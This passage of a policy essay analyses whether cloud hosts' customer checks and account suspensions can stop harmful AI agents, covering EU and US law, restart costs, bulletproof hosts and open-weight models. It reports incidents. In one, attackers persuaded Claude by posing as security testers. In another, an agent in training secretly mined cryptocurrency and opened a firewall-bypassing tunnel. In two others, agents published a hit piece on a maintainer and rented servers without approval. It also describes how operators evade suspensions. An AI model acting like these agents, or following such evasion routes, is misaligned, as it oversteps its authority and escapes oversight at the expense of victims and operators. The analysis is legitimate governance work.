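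The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the customer records a host can keep. A company needs a legal ground to hold personal data, must collect no more than its purpose requires, and must delete the data when it no longer needs them. A host can justify keeping a customer's name and payment details while the account is open, but would struggle to do so for a passport copy kept for years in case the customer's agent misbehaves. A KYC law would supply the legal ground, as anti-money-laundering law does for banks, but the retention period would still have to be proportionate.

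The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter about retaining traffic data than about retaining users' identities. In 2014 it struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years. In 2020 it allowed governments to require general retention of users' identities, and of IP addresses for a limited period to fight serious crime. If the court treated cloud hosts in the same way, requiring them to keep a register of customers would be much safer legally than requiring them to log every address that customers' agents contact.

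Google Cloud describes itself as a "processor" of customer content, which under the GDPR means that it handles personal data on the customer's instructions. A processor would need its own legal ground to search customers' files for its own purposes. When a contract ends, Google agrees to delete the customer's remaining data after a recovery period of up to 30 days and within a further 180 days, unless the law requires storage. An investigator who arrives more than seven months after the contract ends may find no files.

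### A host with a suspicious server

Suppose a customer rents a small server to run an agent. One night the host's network records show the server trying to log in to the websites of 3,000 medical clinics and contacting a model provider between attempts. The host suspects the agent is guessing passwords.

| Law in force | What the host may inspect | What it may or must keep | When it may or must tell the police |
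|---|---|---|---|
| US, no KYC statute | Traffic and billing records; files if its contract allows | Whatever it chooses, unless the police ask it to preserve records | May, with consent, in an emergency or to protect itself |
| US, with a KYC statute | The same | Must keep verified identity for the required period | Must, if the statute creates a reporting duty |
| EU, no KYC statute | Traffic records for security; files within the customer's instructions | Only what it needs, for as long as it needs it | Must, if it suspects a crime that threatens life or safety; otherwise may |
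| EU, with a KYC statute | The same | Must keep verified identity for a proportionate period | Must also report any specific signs listed in the statute |

An American host can warn the clinics and give them the customer's name if its own privacy policy allows. It can give the name to the FBI only under an exception in the Stored Communications Act. One exception covers emergencies, which could include an attack that put patients in danger. The host might also argue that it is protecting its property, since other networks may block its addresses because of the attack. A 2015 statute on sharing information about cyber threats also let hosts share technical evidence, but it was due to expire in September 2025 and has since depended on short extensions. If none of these provisions applies, the clinics can complain to the FBI, which can then subpoena the host for the customer's name.

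A KYC rule like the 2024 proposal would make that name more reliable if the customer were foreign, but it would not require the host to report the attack. A statute modelled on bank reporting would require a report. It would be legally sound if it covered only what the host noticed while running its network. If it also required the host to read the files on the server, Lu's objection that the host was searching on the government's behalf would apply.

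A European host has more freedom to go to the police. The GDPR's preamble recognises both network security and the reporting of possible crimes as legitimate interests, so the host can usually pass on relevant data about a particular incident. The police can also demand the data. Since August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has allowed a French prosecutor to order a German host to identify a customer, normally within ten days. A European KYC statute could also require hosts to report servers that show specific signs of an attack, but it could not require them to monitor every customer to find such servers.

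### The privacy objection and proposed remedies

Even lawful monitoring could let the few dominant cloud companies watch much of society, as Chan and colleagues warn. The problem grows as people delegate more of their lives to agents. A record of what the freelance translator's agent did in a week might list her clients, purchases and medical appointments. A government could misuse such records, and thieves could steal them from a host with poor security.

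Chan and colleagues propose limiting how many records officials see and how detailed those records are. For most purposes, a regulator could receive totals, such as how many agents operate in hospitals, with small random changes to the figures if necessary to hide individuals. Officials who wanted to identify someone would have to request particular records and show a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. Lu would also limit the triggers for mandatory reports to objective measures, such as the amount of computing used. Future chips might report these measures directly, so the host would not have to look at the customer's data.

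Lu concedes that regulators can do less with less information, and that the easiest things to measure may not be the best indicators of danger. This is a serious problem with agents, since the server that attacked the clinics uses very little computing power.

Access on request suits that server better, because the clinics' complaint gives investigators a reason to ask about only one customer. It still depends on hosts keeping some data about every customer. To reduce the risk of misuse, Chan and colleagues suggest exploring ways for users or their representatives to control access to the logs. They also suggest more openness about what hosts collect and what governments request.

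## What suspending a cloud account does to a running agent

A cloud host can shut down a rented server in seconds, whatever is running on it. But an agent consists of software, notes and passwords that its operator can copy to another machine, so the shutdown may stop the agent only until the operator finds another host. The fifth premise of the argument for customer checks, that shutting down the server also stops the agent, may therefore hold only temporarily.

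### What stops in each hosting case

Suppose a host suspends a customer's account because it suspects the customer's agent is guessing passwords at 3,000 medical clinics. In case A, where a cheap server runs the scaffold and calls a model hosted elsewhere, the agent stops. The operator's account with the model provider stays open, as do the email accounts and other services the agent was using. Any clinic password the agent has already guessed will work until the clinic changes it.

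To restart the agent, the operator needs another small server, the scaffold and the agent's memory. Installing the OpenClaw scaffold takes about 20 minutes. The memory is lost if the only copy was on the suspended server, but an operator who makes nightly backups loses at most a day's notes.

If the model provider closes the agent's account instead, the scaffold keeps running with its memory and passwords intact, but gets an error whenever it calls the model for the next step. Programs the agent has already started may keep running if they don't need a model, such as a script that tries passwords from a list. The operator can get the agent working again by entering a key for another provider, and a scaffold with a backup provider can switch automatically.

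Suspension therefore works best in case A if both the server host and the model provider act, but neither normally knows which customer the other is serving. The host could tell the model provider the server's address and the times of its requests, which would usually be enough for the provider to find the matching account. In the United States, the main obstacle would be the host's own privacy policy.

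A managed agent platform, case B, can stop an agent most completely because it runs the loop and usually also holds the memory and the sandbox. The customer then has to rebuild the agent elsewhere, perhaps without its history. If the customer hosts the sandbox, its files survive and programs inside it may keep running. If the customer is a start-up running agents for 5,000 businesses and one of them sends fraudulent invoices, closing the start-up's account shuts down the agents of the other 4,999 too. The platform would do better to have the start-up cut off only the offending business.

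In case C, closing the account stops both the scaffold and the model, and there is no separate model provider account to close. But the operator can download the open-weight model again. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in under 15 minutes. Finding available AI chips may take longer, especially for a large fleet.

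| Case and who acts | What stops | What survives | What a restart takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: server host | Scaffold | Model account, passwords, backups | Another small server |
| A: model provider | The model's answers | Scaffold, memory, passwords, programs already running | A key for another model |
| B: platform operator | The loop, and usually the model, memory and sandbox | Passwords, exported files, a sandbox the customer hosts | Rebuilding the agent elsewhere |
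| C: chip host | Scaffold and model | Passwords, backups, public copies of the model | AI chips at another host |
| D: no host | Nothing | Everything | Nothing |

In case D, other companies can still obstruct the agent. Its internet provider can disconnect it, and the services it uses can close its accounts.

### Who noticed and who acted in three incidents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts against about 30 organisations, a handful of which succeeded. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators persuaded Claude to help by posing as employees of security firms testing clients' defences, but their sustained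 activity eventually led to their detection. Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned victims and contacted the authorities.

Anthropic does not mention a cloud host's customer records, and notes that it could see only the group's use of Claude. The bans ended the group's access to Claude, but the group still had the files in which Claude had listed stolen passwords, discovered systems and progress so far. Those files had let the group resume after interruptions and pass work between operators, and a different model could have read them. Identity checks might have helped Anthropic test the group's claim that it worked for a security firm, though a state agency can probably arrange a convincing false employer.

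*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper about a programming agent called ROME, describes an incident that the cloud host's equipment detected first. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The researchers, who were Alibaba Cloud customers, initially suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. When the alerts recurred, they compared the times with their own logs and found that the agent had made the connections without being told to. It had diverted AI chips to mining and opened a tunnel to an outside address, which could have let someone there bypass the firewall's limits on incoming traffic.

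The researchers then worked on the agent's training to make such behaviour less likely. The paper does not say that customer records played any part in the discovery, and Alibaba Cloud hardly needed them to alert a cooperative customer. Suspending the account would have stopped the agent along with the whole training project. ROME was still in training, but a firewall could flag the same traffic from a deployed agent.

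In February 2026, an agent published a blog post attacking a maintainer of matplotlib, a program for drawing charts, who had rejected its code. The maintainer was the first to notice, and he described the agent as "of unknown ownership" in his account in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent's operator later came forward and deleted the server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* The agent was a copy of OpenClaw that switched between models from several providers, so a ban by any one of them might not have stopped it.

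Nothing in these accounts suggests that the server's host noticed the agent, acted against it or supplied a name. A verified customer record might have identified the operator sooner, if someone with the authority to ask had known which host to approach. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer called for rules on operators' liability and on tracing an agent's owner, which platforms would have a duty to enforce. The operator's deletion made the agent's files unrecoverable, so a host that closes an account after a complaint should copy the disk first, if the law and its contract allow.

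Three incidents are too few to tell how often hosts' records matter. Published cases also overrepresent misuse found by model providers, because Anthropic investigates misuse and writes about it. In another analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, all found by its own safeguards or investigators. Server hosts may close many accounts for spam or hacking without learning that an agent was responsible.

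### Moving to another host

Some operators prepare to lose their servers and accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that distributed malware from "disposable hosting servers". The group also had AI register internet domains and configure the servers that sent its phishing emails. A suspension does little to disrupt such a group, because software can set up the next server.

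Some attackers have run their agents on other people's model accounts. A French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking political parties, media organisations and their suppliers using stolen API keys, the credentials that programs use to call a model. His software rotated the keys so that his requests blended in with the owners' requests. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks. A provider can cancel a stolen key without closing the victim's account, but an attacker with a supply of keys switches to another.

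Anthropic also found a Russian-speaking criminal preparing verified accounts. His bots signed up with exchanges and marketplaces, passed automated identity checks and saved the accounts for later. He also lured people to fake verification pages that relayed a real identity check, then captured their documents and the verified session. Anthropic does not report that he used either method on cloud hosts. If these methods work there, an operator could have a replacement account ready before the first suspension.

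An agent may be able to start the replacement servers itself. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that in May an agent with access to an AWS account rented five servers, each with 48 virtual processors, to scan a hobbyists' network. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled the task. No human approved the purchase, and the bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, though AWS later reduced it to $1,894. All five servers were on one account, so AWS could have stopped them together. An agent with credentials for a second host could have rented servers there too. No agent in the incidents described here responded to a suspension by moving itself.

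The effect of repeated suspensions depends on how quickly the host acts and how quickly the operator recovers:

share of time running = time before suspension ÷ (time before suspension + time to restart)

Stricter customer checks could reduce how much of the time a harmful agent runs, even if the operator always restarts it after a suspension. In an invented example, a host takes two days to notice the agent and the operator takes an hour to restart it elsewhere, so the agent runs 98 percent of the time. If stricter identity checks delay each restart by three days, the share falls to about 40 percent. If the host instead detects the agent within two hours and the restart still takes one, the share is 67 percent. An operator with a stock of verified accounts could avoid most of the effect of stricter checks.

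### Hosts that ignore abuse

Operators can also rent from a "bulletproof" host, which knowingly leases servers to criminals and ignores complaints and court orders. In November 2025, nine agencies from six countries, led by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, published guidance on these hosts. The guidance, *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), notes that the hosts increasingly resell capacity they have stolen or leased from legitimate companies.

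CISA and its partners recommend that internet service providers run "know your customer" checks, to make it harder for bulletproof hosts to lease their infrastructure. They advise providers to collect proof of identity, company details and bank details, which providers can test with a one-cent payment. They also advise making applicants send a verification code to the provider, because bulletproof hosts often use email addresses and phone numbers that can receive messages but not send them. These recommendations are not legally binding.

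The agencies also want providers to share lists of malicious addresses and filter traffic from them. They suggest an industry code under which providers would block a bulletproof host's address ranges for a set time, such as 90 days, and repeat the block if the responsible network had not removed the offenders. But a bulletproof host can obtain a new network number in two to five business days and move its addresses there. Blocking a whole network can also cut off innocent customers who share it.

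Governments have also used sanctions. The United States, Britain and Australia jointly sanctioned two Russian hosts in 2025, Zservers in February and Media Land in November. The US Treasury sanctioned a third, Aeza Group, in July. Americans generally may not do business with sanctioned companies, so an American cloud provider cannot rent them capacity. The effect is similar to that of the special measures in the 2024 proposal, but sanctions already have a legal basis. Companies can evade them, however. In November the Treasury also sanctioned Hypercore, a British-registered company that it said Aeza had used to move its network addresses after the July sanctions.

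CISA hopes that pressure on bulletproof hosts will push criminals towards legitimate hosts that answer complaints. Customer checks would then be more useful for agents, because more of the worst operators would face them. Stricter checks at legitimate hosts have the opposite effect, as when VPN companies moved their servers out of India after its 2022 rule.

In case A, an agent on a bulletproof host still depends on a model provider, which could refuse requests from known bulletproof networks. The operator could get around this by sending the requests through a proxy, or by running an open-weight model if the host has suitable chips.

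### How much of the market the largest providers hold

If a few companies supplied nearly all cloud computing, a customer they all refused would have few places to go. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). Amazon took 26 percent, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, or 61 percent in total. Alibaba and Oracle followed with 4 percent each. The three largest had held 63 percent a year earlier (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025).

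These are shares of spending, which may differ from shares of computing capacity because prices vary. Even so, rules covering only Amazon, Microsoft and Google would probably leave customers many alternatives. The other companies took in about $65 billion in that quarter, and some of the fastest-growing ones, such as CoreWeave, specialise in AI chips.

Market shares are an even poorer guide to where small agents run. A million servers rented at five dollars a month would bring in $15 million a quarter, less than 0.01 percent of the total, so a host could run a large share of all case A agents and not appear in the rankings.

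### Open-weight models and private hardware

The most far-reaching objection is that no cloud provider can suspend an agent that runs a capable open-weight model on private hardware. *Beyond Training* cites an argument that efficient open-weight models make control through cloud providers partly obsolete, because operators no longer depend on a few companies to run their models. It also cites a warning that restricting open-weight models without controlling hardware would only move the risk elsewhere.

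An agent does not always need much hardware. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. Such a model is weaker than the best commercial ones, but it may be good enough to write fraudulent emails. If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, the same card will be able to run more capable agents each year.

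Supporters of cloud duties reply that large fleets still need data centres. Heim and colleagues base their scheme on the large number of specialised chips needed to serve the most advanced models to many users. On the earlier estimate, ten thousand busy agents need about 1,400 H100s, which draw nearly two megawatts, roughly as much as 1,500 American homes. Few operators could install that many chips privately or replace them overnight after a suspension.

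*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that operators could still split their fleet among other providers or countries. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many governments adopting it, since AI companies might otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. A company that can afford its own data centre could avoid cloud providers, though the building and its power supply would be hard to hide.

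Attackers' behaviour is some evidence that open-weight models cannot yet replace commercial ones. The Chinese espionage group used Claude although it could have downloaded an open-weight model that nobody could take away. The Russian-speaking criminal with the verified accounts tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and failed. These attackers evidently thought better or more convenient models were worth the risk of a ban. But Anthropic can observe only people who use Claude, so its reports cannot show how many others have switched to open-weight models.

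The case for suspension is strongest when operators don't want their agents to do harm. The freelance translator would probably want a host to stop her agent from sending out clients' contracts, and would not restart it until she had fixed the fault. The retailer with ten thousand agents has a reputation to protect and cannot quickly find another 1,400 chips. Both might also stop their agents after a phone call, so a correct phone number may be as useful as the power to close the account.

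Raising the cost of relocation matters most for petty fraudsters, who may not be able to afford a new false identity for every account. Faster detection would also give them less time to earn back what they spent on each account.

The objection about private hardware applies to a skilled attacker who needs only a few agents. Such an attacker can keep backups and spare accounts, and may be able to run the model at home. State agencies can do the same on a larger scale. *Beyond Training* examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of models and judged none adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. Suspending these operators' accounts may still interrupt an attack and give victims time to change their passwords, but the host has to notice the attack first.
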